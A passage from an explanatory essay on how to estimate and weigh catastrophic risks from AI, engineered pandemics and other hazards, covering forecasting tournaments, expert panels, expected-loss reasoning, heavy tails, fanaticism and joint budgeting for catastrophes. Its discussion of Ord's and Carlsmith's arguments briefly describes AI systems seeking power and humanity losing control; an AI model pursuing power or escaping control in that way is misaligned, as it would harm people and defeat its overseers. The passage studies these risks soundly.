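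The choice of experts probably affected the medians too. Commenters on the announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting on effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. The institute doesn't appear to have repeated this test on the experts, who presumably held firmer views beforehand.

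### How the forecasts have done

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for experts. Both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

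This is only a weak reason to trust the experts more about AI extinction. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than extending existing trends. People who did well on the short-run questions also did not share a particular view about long-run risk. A wrong forecast about mathematics is some evidence about how fast AI is improving, but little evidence about whether a highly capable system would kill anyone.

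The long-run forecasts may never be clearly tested. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, survival until 2100 would hardly show whether 3 percent or 0.4 percent had been right. Someone who started out equally confident in both figures would then be about 51 percent confident in the lower one.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

Later panels have answered narrower questions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters in 2025. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if LLMs reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems.

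Parry, Williams and colleagues then used the novice trial to check such judgments in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the results were known, they asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the LLM group would finish the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, expecting 30 and 40 percent, so their lab expertise apparently didn't help them predict how beginners would do.

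After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the spread of estimates narrowed. Participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not explain the whole change. But XPT participants still disagreed after seeing one another's forecasts and discussing them for months, so the trial's results seem to have reduced disagreement in a way that discussion had not.

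The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts who forecast the effects of AI as a whole. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey of May and June 2026, in which experts estimated the risk under different assumptions about AI progress. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate is 10 percent for an AI catastrophe and 15 percent for a catastrophe from any cause.

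The same panel gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Fifty deaths is close to the threshold in California's law, so a headline about "catastrophic AI risk" could report 62 percent or a few percent from the same experts, depending on the definition. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a separate panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely. For that panel, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

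### Arguing from general principles

The best-known estimates come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. His figures are not directly comparable with the XPT's because they include catastrophes short of extinction and run to 2120.

Ord reached the AI figure in two steps. He thought there was about an even chance that people would build AI systems more capable than humans at nearly everything within a century, which roughly matched surveys of AI researchers. If they did, he thought there was about a 1 in 5 chance that humanity would lose control of its future, which makes the overall risk about 1 in 10. The second step rests on the argument that people control what happens to other species because of their intelligence, so something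 more intelligent could end up controlling what happens to people, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system shares human aims.

He estimated the risk from engineered pandemics by judgment, without a similar multiplication, after weighing the history of state weapons programs, the record of laboratory escapes and the falling cost of biotechnology. He warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

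Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, divided the AI argument into more steps in a 2021 report. In the version Hadshar quotes, he gave a 65 percent chance that powerful planning systems would become feasible by 2070, and 80 percent that there would be strong incentives to deploy them. He gave 40 percent to safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and 65 percent to some deployed systems seeking power in ways that do serious damage, say more than $1 trillion. Each figure assumes the earlier steps hold, and multiplied together they give about 14 percent. Two further steps, from damage to permanent loss of control, reduced the total to about 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. Critics can see which steps they disagree with, but small changes to several steps can change the result a lot. Raising all four figures by ten points increases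 the 14 percent to 25, and lowering them all by ten points reduces it to 6.

Skeptics also argue from general principles. In the XPT, they argued that people would defend themselves, that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organize, and that an AI system would gain little by hunting down people in remote places. Others answered that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Brown and Duguid's view that society slows dangerous technologies also rests on a general principle. All of these arguments seem reasonable, but no observation so far settles how much weight each deserves.

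Neither Ord nor the XPT gives a separate figure for robotics. In the 2026 panel, autonomous or AI-assisted military systems ranked behind infrastructure errors and cyberattacks as expected causes of a major harm event, and the rapid-progress scenario includes machines that do physical work as well as people do. The forecasters treated robots as part of AI, so officials cannot derive a probability for drone swarms alone from these figures.

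### When the argument itself is wrong

Some dangers look negligible because an expert has calculated a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation only gives the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Call the disaster X and the soundness of the argument A. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, and readers think there is a 0.999 chance that its argument is sound. Suppose they also think that, if the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then

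P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Mistakes are common enough to matter when estimating risks. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They look for errors in the theory, the model that applies it, and the arithmetic. The arithmetic can fail even when the stakes are obvious. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American physicists overlooked a reaction in the bomb's lithium, and it yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so.

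A flawed argument can overstate a middling probability as easily as understate it, but a figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so correcting a flaw could raise it far more than lower it. A second, independent argument greatly reduces the estimated risk. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, and the total drops to about two in a billion. In practice, the arguments may not be independent, because two teams that learned the same theory may make the same mistake.

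The weak point of the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. In the example it is one in a thousand, but if readers think it is one in a million, the total is only two in a billion. They have to judge that chance with the same methods whose reliability is in doubt. The correction also hardly changes high estimates. A small chance of error might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent. The correction therefore matters mainly for reassuringly low estimates, such as a calculation that an engineered microbe has a one in a billion chance of surviving outside the laboratory. It applies less directly to the XPT, where forecasters had to give figures that already allowed for their own mistakes.

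### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use these estimates for AI at all. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that there are no cases similar to AI extinction to count and no theory to calculate its probability from, which makes it an example of what Knight called uncertainty. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and nobody can check whether they are good at judging such rare events. The usual scoring rules barely penalize someone who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments should justify restrictions to the people they restrict, and that a guess expressed as a percentage is not a justification. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be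 negligible.

The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still imply one when they decide. If a safeguard costing $1 billion would certainly prevent a $1 trillion loss, a government that weighs only the money and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 1 in 1,000. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price similarly argues that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, but officials still had to decide.

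The reply is right that nobody can avoid the judgment. But the refusal in the example shows at most that the government put the chance below a threshold, and it might have refused for reasons unrelated to probability, such as legal limits on its powers. The reply also doesn't improve the estimates. In Hadshar's comparison, published estimates for AI range from 0.0005 percent to Ord's 10 percent by 2120, a factor of 20,000, and differences in definition explain only some of that gap. If a law banned any system with more than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, the outcome would depend almost entirely on whom the regulator asked.

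Some decisions depend less on the exact probabilities. XPT experts and superforecasters gave probabilities of extinction from AI that differed about eightfold, yet both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000. Estimates can also be more useful when they are about the change in a risk instead of its total size. Williams proposes asking forecasters how the risk would differ under particular policies, or asking about things people can observe within a few years, such as the share of DNA-synthesis companies that screen their orders.

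## Multiplying probability by harm, and why extreme cases dominate the sum

The usual way to combine a probability with a harm is to multiply the two. Expected loss is the sum of these products over all possible outcomes:

expected loss = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + (p₃ × h₃) + ...

The expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability, p, multiplied by its harm, h. In an invented example, a virus laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting an outbreak that kills 2,000 people, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 5 million. The outbreak contributes 2 expected deaths a year and the pandemic 50, for a total of 52. If better equipment halved both probabilities for $13 million a year, it would save 26 lives a year on average, at $500,000 each. An official could then compare that price with the price of saving a life by monitoring AI systems or jamming drones.

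One reason to multiply probability by harm is that budgets are limited, and any division of the money compares the dangers anyway. If officials write the comparison down, critics can point out that a probability looks ten times too high or that an outcome is missing, which they can't do with an official's hunch. Another reason is that across many small, independent hazards, actual losses tend to be close to expected losses, so a government that minimizes expected loss will probably lose the fewest lives. Insurers rely on the same principle.

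The argument that losses average out over time is much weaker for catastrophes. A hazard that kills 1,000 people in a single accident every year has the same expected loss, 1,000 deaths a year, as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million. Over a century, the first hazard kills 100,000 people. The second has a 99 percent chance of killing nobody and a 1 percent chance of killing at least 10 million, so a century is too short for its losses to average out. Hospitals can also cope with 1,000 deaths a year, but 10 million at once might overwhelm them and cause further deaths that the calculation left out.

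### Curves of frequency and number

Safety engineers show this difference with a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often events kill N or more people. For the yearly accident, the curve is flat at once a year up to 1,000 deaths and then drops to zero. For the rarer hazard, it is flat at once in 10,000 years up to 10 million deaths. The area under each curve is the expected loss, which is 1,000 deaths a year for both hazards even though the curves have very different shapes.

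Regulators draw a line across the chart and treat any hazard whose curve rises above it as intolerable. The British line starts from a criterion set by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) says that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years. HSE later estimated that about 50 of the country's roughly 1,400 major chemical sites exceeded this limit. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers such sites, an operator with an intolerable risk must reduce it almost regardless of cost. For risks in a middle region, operators must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, with more thorough evidence for larger risks. For the lowest risks, following good practice may be enough.

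Engineers often extend the British criterion so that accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. Both imaginary hazards would then exceed their limits by the same factor, 100,000. The Netherlands has used a criterion under which accidents with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times as rare. Its limit is once in 100,000 years for ten deaths and once in 10 million years for a hundred. If we extend that criterion to both hazards, the one that could kill 10 million people exceeds its limit by a factor 10,000 times as large as the yearly accident does.

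The steeper line fits the observation in TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* that society generally worries more about many deaths in one event than about the same number spread over several. But a government that acts on this worry may spend more to save a life from a large accident than from a small one, and so save fewer people in total. The statisticians Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997 that such lines also lead to inconsistent decisions, because a hazard can fail at one point on the chart despite being much safer everywhere else. A company might also pass the test by splitting one dangerous site into two.

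F-N curves are also hard to use for catastrophes, because there are no past frequencies to plot. At 10 million deaths, the Dutch line would allow at most one event in 10^17 years, about seven million times the age of the universe. No laboratory could show that its risk was that low, because the chance of a mistake in its calculation would be far higher.

### When the cap decides the answer

Both imaginary hazards have a known maximum. Suppose instead that the chance of a disaster killing more than x people is x to the power −0.5, for x of at least 1. Half of all disasters then kill four people or fewer, but one in 100 kills more than 10,000 and one in 1,000 kills more than a million. If no disaster can kill more than M people, the average toll is

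1 + ∫₁ᴹ x^(−0.5) dx = 2√M − 1

With a cap of one million deaths, the average death toll is about 2,000. With a cap of eight billion, roughly the world's population, it is about 179,000, even though the ordinary disasters are the same in both cases. Half of the larger average comes from a 1 in 89,000 chance that everybody dies.

A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme events are common enough to dominate the average. People's heights do not have one, because even the tallest person in a city hardly changes the average height. Past records can mislead badly when the tail is heavy. In a record of 100 disasters from this distribution, the worst would typically have killed about 21,000 people, and the average would be a few hundred deaths. That average would be several hundred times too low if the cap on deaths were eight billion.

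An exponent of 0.5 is realistic for at least one kind of disaster. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, estimated in 2018 that the exponent for battle deaths in large wars between states is about 0.53. In 2020, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb also found a very heavy tail in the death tolls of historical epidemics. These results describe events that humanity survived, so they can't show whether the pattern continues up to extinction. For anyone who counts future generations, as Parfit did, the harm of extinction is much greater than eight billion deaths.

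### The dismal theorem

A single assumption about the worst case can therefore determine the result of the whole calculation. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this problem is very hard to avoid when losses could be unlimited. He made the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly this holds. At the usual value of 2, people whose consumption has fallen to a hundredth of its former level value an extra dollar 10,000 times as much as they did before.

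He then supposed that the growth of future consumption follows a bell curve. If economists knew how wide the curve was, terrible outcomes would be rare enough to keep the average value of an extra dollar in the future finite. But they have to estimate the width from limited data, which can't rule out a very wide curve. When Weitzman averaged over all the possible widths, he got a curve with a heavier tail, known as Student's t distribution. On this curve, as disasters get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra dollar rises. The average is then infinite, so people today should give up almost anything to guarantee a little extra consumption in the future.

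Weitzman knew that an infinite answer was useless, so he set a minimum level of consumption. He based it on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilization ending, as economists do when they calculate the value of a statistical life. His "dismal theorem" states that, for any finite amount of data, the answer grows without limit as the value placed on civilization's survival does. The minimum makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on a value that nobody knows how to measure.

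His model shows how much that number matters. Call the value λ (lambda), measured per person as a multiple of current consumption, and let p be the probability of a catastrophe that ends life. With risk aversion of 2, society's willingness to pay to remove the danger, as a share of its consumption, works out as

pλ / (1 + pλ)

In Weitzman's example, p is 0.5 percent and λ is 1,000, and society would pay about 83 percent of its consumption. If λ is 100, which he considered roughly right for an individual life, the formula gives 33 percent. Neither figure could serve as a budget, and an analyst can get from one to the other by changing λ, without any new information about the danger.

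The theorem requires that losses could be practically unlimited, that prior knowledge does not rule out a very wide curve, and that people remain averse to risk however poor they become. Weitzman thought climate change fit these conditions. He listed biotechnology and runaway computer systems among other candidates but considered them less worrying. For example, he argued that genetically modified crops were unlikely to overrun wild plants because natural selection had already tried countless mutations. This argument is reasonable for crops but doesn't apply to mirror bacteria, which evolution has apparently never produced.

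The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, agreed that extreme cases can matter a great deal but thought Weitzman's conditions rarely hold. He illustrated them with earthquakes. Suppose planners who consider only the worst earthquake in 100 years forbid building within 100 meters of a fault. As they consider rarer and rarer earthquakes, the safe distance usually levels off. In the case the dismal theorem describes, it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 meters.

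Nordhaus found two assumptions unrealistic. The first was that zero consumption is infinitely bad, which would mean that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. The second was that only data limit how bad the outcome could be. Physics can also set limits, and he estimated from ancient ice that doubling carbon dioxide would not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. He also noted that Weitzman's model contains no policies. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they don't affect which policy is best.

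He then tested how heavy the tail is, using economic declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for declines of more than 15 percent. He calculated that even with an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. For declines of more than 70 percent, the exponent was only about 2.4, but this estimate had a large margin of error and much of the evidence came from Liberia. All these countries could also trade with a functioning outside world, which the victims of a global catastrophe could not do.

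Nordhaus showed that the infinite result depends on special assumptions. But Weitzman had already pointed out that if we limit the worst case, the amount worth spending still depends on the limit we choose. Climate researchers have ice cores, but no comparable record exists for estimating how bad a loss of control to AI might be. Nordhaus included "robotic enslavement" among the extreme events that deserve attention.

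### The apocalypse fallacy

Some critics think that including extreme cases at all makes rational comparison impossible. The philosopher Don Howard calls including them the "apocalypse fallacy" in *Apocalyptomania* and a companion post. He first used the term about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. He wrote that if a possible pandemic is bad enough, its harm outweighs even the lowest probability. He objected that any discovery might lead to an unforeseen catastrophe, so the same reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that people should never do anything new. He made the same argument about AI, and in *AI vs The Bomb* he applied it to the warnings about extinction that AI executives signed in 2023.

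Howard is right about infinite losses. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a one in a trillion chance of disaster counts as much as an even chance. The problem is worse than he suggests, because doing nothing isn't safe either. For example, stopping virus research might leave people defenseless against a natural pandemic. Continuing the research and stopping it then both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation cannot rank them.

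When losses are finite, though, tiny probabilities don't necessarily dominate the sum. A one in a trillion chance of killing eight billion people has an expected loss of 0.008 deaths, far less than many ordinary factories have. The objection applies mainly to people who treat extinction as infinitely bad, or who count so many future lives that the total is practically unlimited. More had made a similar complaint when he compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager.

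Howard also objects to every input. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he regards the probabilities of unprecedented events as guesses, and he adds that suffering has no objective measure and that nobody can list all the consequences of a discovery. An analyst can therefore justify almost any policy and make it look scientific. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. He writes that nuclear winter rests on solid science while extinction from AI has no scientific basis. Without a good theory, the probability is unknown, but that doesn't make it negligible. He was also wrong to argue that companies would build only specialized AI because the market demanded it. He still sees some value in thinking through the consequences of an action as thoroughly and honestly as possible.

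### Fanaticism

Philosophers have also studied this problem with finite rewards. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1 percent, so each looks like a good deal. The person dies that night after accepting 50,000 swaps, which had left less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years.

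To avoid this ending, the person has to refuse one of the swaps, however large the reward, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Otherwise they must accept what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and others call fanaticism. The same problem arises for disasters. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes a fanatic as someone who believes that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. A government with this view might let a million people die to slightly reduce the chance of something sufficiently terrible.

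A simple way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in the eighteenth century. People do this every day when they ignore the chance of a meteorite hitting them. But the threshold is arbitrary, and a tiny change in probability can determine whether a danger is counted at all. Small risks also add up. Suppose regulators ignore anything below one in a million a year, and 10,000 laboratories each have a one in two million chance of starting a pandemic each year. The regulators would ignore every laboratory, but together the laboratories would start a pandemic about every 200 years. Weitzman also objected that a small and imprecise probability is not the same as zero.

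Another solution is to cap the harm score that any outcome can receive. Enormous disasters can no longer dominate the sum, but the differences between them almost disappear. Suppose an official scores a disaster that kills D million people as D / (D + 100). A billion deaths score about 0.91 and eight billion score about 0.99. The official would then prefer a 50 percent chance that everybody dies to a 55 percent chance that a billion people die, because the first has a lower expected score (0.494 compared with 0.500). A higher cap would avoid this result but let extreme cases dominate again.

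Limits of this kind can also make current decisions depend on the distant past. If the limit applies to all the suffering in history, the amount of suffering in ancient Egypt affects how much a new disaster adds to the total, and so which precaution is best today. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) defends the fanatical view on the grounds that avoiding it has this and other serious drawbacks. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the Egyptian argument against Russell's criticism.

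Many people who worry about these technologies say they don't need to answer the paradox, because the probabilities are not tiny. Lipsitch and Galvani made this case about gain-of-function research in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They estimated from past laboratory infections that ten high-security American laboratories working for ten years would have nearly a 20 percent chance of infecting at least one worker. If one such infection in ten started a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic would be about 2 percent. For AI, even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 260, comes to about 30 million expected deaths.

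For governments this is probably the best of the three replies, but it depends entirely on disputed estimates. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such experiments in Rotterdam, calculated in 2015 that work like his should cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That figure is so low that the main risk would come from a flaw in the argument behind it, but it shows how widely informed people can disagree. In *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2020) wrote that the pandemic had supported some arguments on each side.

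Tiny probabilities also come up when a government chooses a particular precaution. The chance of a catastrophe may be several percent, but one research grant or inspection might reduce it by only a millionth of a percentage point. If extinction counts as eight billion deaths, that reduction is worth 80 lives on average. If it also counts as the loss of 10^16 future lives, a figure the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered, the same reduction is worth 100 million.

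## Budgeting for several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that when precautions cost a noticeable share of everything a society consumes, it can be a mistake to approve every one that, judged on its own, is worth more than it costs. An official who works out the expected loss from AI, engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons separately could therefore approve the wrong set of precautions. This is the strongest economic reason for assessing the three technologies together.

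### Two catastrophes and one budget

In the simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless people prevent them, and each will halve consumption. If both happen, consumption will fall to a quarter of today's level. Risk aversion is 2, so the welfare from consuming an amount C is −1/C. Total welfare is the sum of welfare today and welfare at the future date, and averting a catastrophe takes a share of consumption at both times.

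If there were only one catastrophe, people would give up at most 33 percent of their consumption to avert it. If there were also a second one that nobody averted, which economists call a background risk, they would give up 40 percent to avert the first. They would give up more because the second catastrophe would leave them poorer, and poorer people gain more from each dollar they keep. To avert both, they would give up 60 percent, which is less than twice 40 because each further sacrifice hurts more.

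Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, since each is worth 40 percent.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society does best by averting exactly one of the two identical catastrophes. After paying for that, people would give up only 33 percent of what they have left to avert the other, but averting it costs 35 percent. An analyst who studied either catastrophe alone could not discover that society should leave one in place.

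### Seven catastrophes

The full model has many kinds of catastrophe. Each kind strikes at random, can strike repeatedly, and permanently reduces consumption by a random share. Society pays for prevention with a permanent tax. Let w be the willingness to pay to avert a catastrophe and τ (tau) the cost of averting it, both as shares of consumption. With risk aversion of 2, Martin and Pindyck define the benefit and cost in terms of welfare as

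B = w / (1 − w) and K = τ / (1 − τ)

They then prove that benefits add but costs multiply. Society should choose the set of catastrophes that makes this fraction as large as possible:

(1 + B₁ + B₂ + ...) / ((1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × ...)

Another project is worth adding to the set only if its B/K exceeds 1 plus the total benefits of the projects already in the set. Each catastrophe that society averts therefore raises the B/K that the remaining projects need.

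So officials can't safely start with the worst danger and work down the list. In one example, averting a large catastrophe is worth 50 percent of consumption and costs 33 percent, while averting each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5 percent and costs 20 percent. A society that can avert only one should choose the large one. If it can avert more, averting all three is better, and averting only the two smaller ones is best.

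Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven real dangers, using what they call rough figures. In this table, "avert" marks the dangers that belong in the best set.

| Danger | Average interval | Drop in consumption | Cost of averting | Worth at risk aversion 2 | Worth at risk aversion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 50 years | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% (avert) | 30.9% (avert) |
| Climate catastrophe | 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% (avert) |
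| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% (avert) | 14.1% (avert) |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7% (avert) | 7.9% |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1% (avert) | 9.6% (avert) |
| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1% (avert) | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Each of the seven projects is worth more than it costs, whether risk aversion is 2 or 4. Even so, society should carry out only five of them when risk aversion is 2, leaving out climate and earthquakes. When it is 4, society should carry out four, adding climate and dropping bioterrorism and storms.

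Climate and bioterrorism change places because a climate catastrophe is rare but severe, while the assumed bioterrorist attack is more frequent and much milder. The more a society dislikes being very poor, the more it will pay to avoid the climate catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck treat risk aversion as a choice for policymakers and say that no single value is correct. Two governments with the same data could therefore fund protection against different catastrophes without either making a mistake.

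The best set also depends on the damage estimates. Martin and Pindyck assumed that a bioterrorist attack would kill few people and cost 3 percent of consumption, mainly through panic and lost trade. If it cost 6 percent, bioterrorism would be in the best set under their formula at either level of risk aversion. If the attack were as deadly as their mega-virus, which kills 3.5 percent of the population, it would be among the most important items in their table, which does not include AI.

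### Where the model stops working

The model requires a known average rate for each catastrophe, but published estimates for AI differ by a factor of thousands. It also treats the death of 1 percent of people as equal to a 5 percent drop in everyone's consumption, because it assumes a life is worth six times lifetime consumption. That value again comes from people facing small risks.

A more serious difficulty is that the model can't handle catastrophes that are too severe on average. It assumes that loss sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, and it breaks down if the average loss reaches 50 percent of consumption when risk aversion is 2, or 25 percent when it is 4. With the five-to-one conversion, those limits correspond to the deaths of 10 and 5 percent of the population. AI catastrophes as the XPT defined them are worse than either limit, so an analyst who added a row for them would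 have to cap the losses, and the cap would largely determine the answer, as in Weitzman's model.

The ordinary cost-benefit rule still works if welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, which corresponds to risk aversion of 1. It also works if both prevention and catastrophes change the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, although Martin and Pindyck consider this a less reasonable way to model costs.

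A few small projects barely affect each other's value. Suppose a country spends 0.01 percent of its consumption on screening DNA orders, and this removes a small part of one risk. The country is hardly poorer or safer afterwards, so the value of its AI safety program is almost unchanged. Separate budgets are good enough at that scale. The argument for a joint calculation becomes strong only if governments consider spending one percent or more of national income.

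### Whether biotechnology comes first

In Martin and Pindyck's model, people survive every catastrophe but are poorer, so a danger that nobody averts makes averting the others more valuable. A risk of extinction has the opposite effect. If a plague might kill everyone, preventing extinction by AI is worth less, because the people saved from AI might die in the plague. A 10 percent chance of such a plague reduces the value by about 10 percent. Preventing one cause of extinction therefore makes preventing the others more worthwhile.

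*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) takes this reasoning to an extreme. A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that it could do no harm if it were cut off from the world, because it would need tools such as weapons, laboratories or the ability to persuade people. People already control several tools that could end civilization, so he reasons that a superintelligence would only add one more potential user.

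He puts this into a formula. If N people act independently and each has a probability P of ending civilization in any given year, the median time until somebody does so is about

0.69 / (N × P) years

With 3,000 capable biologists and a probability of one in a million each, this gives a median of 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same probability to the group would shorten the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years and the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. Sotos concludes that money should go first to controlling dangerous biology and the specialized software that makes it easier.

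The formula is correct, but the conclusion comes from assuming that the machine is about as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5 percent chance of ending civilization each year, equivalent to 50,000 biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 would reduce the median from 231 years to about 13. He argues that a world with 50,000 capable people is more probable and will come sooner than such a machine, but that is a forecast the formula doesn't support.

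The probability of one in a million is also invented. When Sotos applies it to the roughly 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques, the median survival time for civilization is only 3.8 years. If that estimate had been right in 2021, civilization would have had about a 40 percent chance of lasting until now, so its survival is only weak evidence against the estimate. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a single new laboratory method or safeguard could change the risk from thousands of people at once.

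*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025) supports part of the argument. King and colleagues used specialized AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. So software far short of superintelligence can already design a working virus. However, the viruses were harmless to people, and the designers were experts with a good laboratory. The novice trial is little help here because Sotos counts trained biologists.

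His prediction that attackers would stay ahead of defenders looks less certain. He argued that a virus can spread before anyone has a vaccine and that breaking a living body is easier than repairing it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer. The software that DNA companies use to screen orders missed many of the new versions. After the developers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The defenders found the weakness and repaired much of it before any known attack, but they had the advantage of starting first, and screening orders is much easier than stopping an outbreak.

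Sotos also expected specialized biological software to arrive well before dangerous general systems. General-purpose models' scores on biology tests and research on autonomous cyber agents suggest that the two were developing side by side by 2026. This makes it hard to justify protecting against biological threats first and leaving AI for later.

### Whether it matters who has control

Michael Nielsen, a scientist known for his work on quantum computing, agrees with Sotos that people pay too much attention to machines escaping control, but he expects superintelligence to make an enormous difference. In a 2025 essay, he asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one, but if one is possible, AI systems that speed up science might find it in years instead of centuries and give many more people the means to use it.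 He therefore thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines use it.

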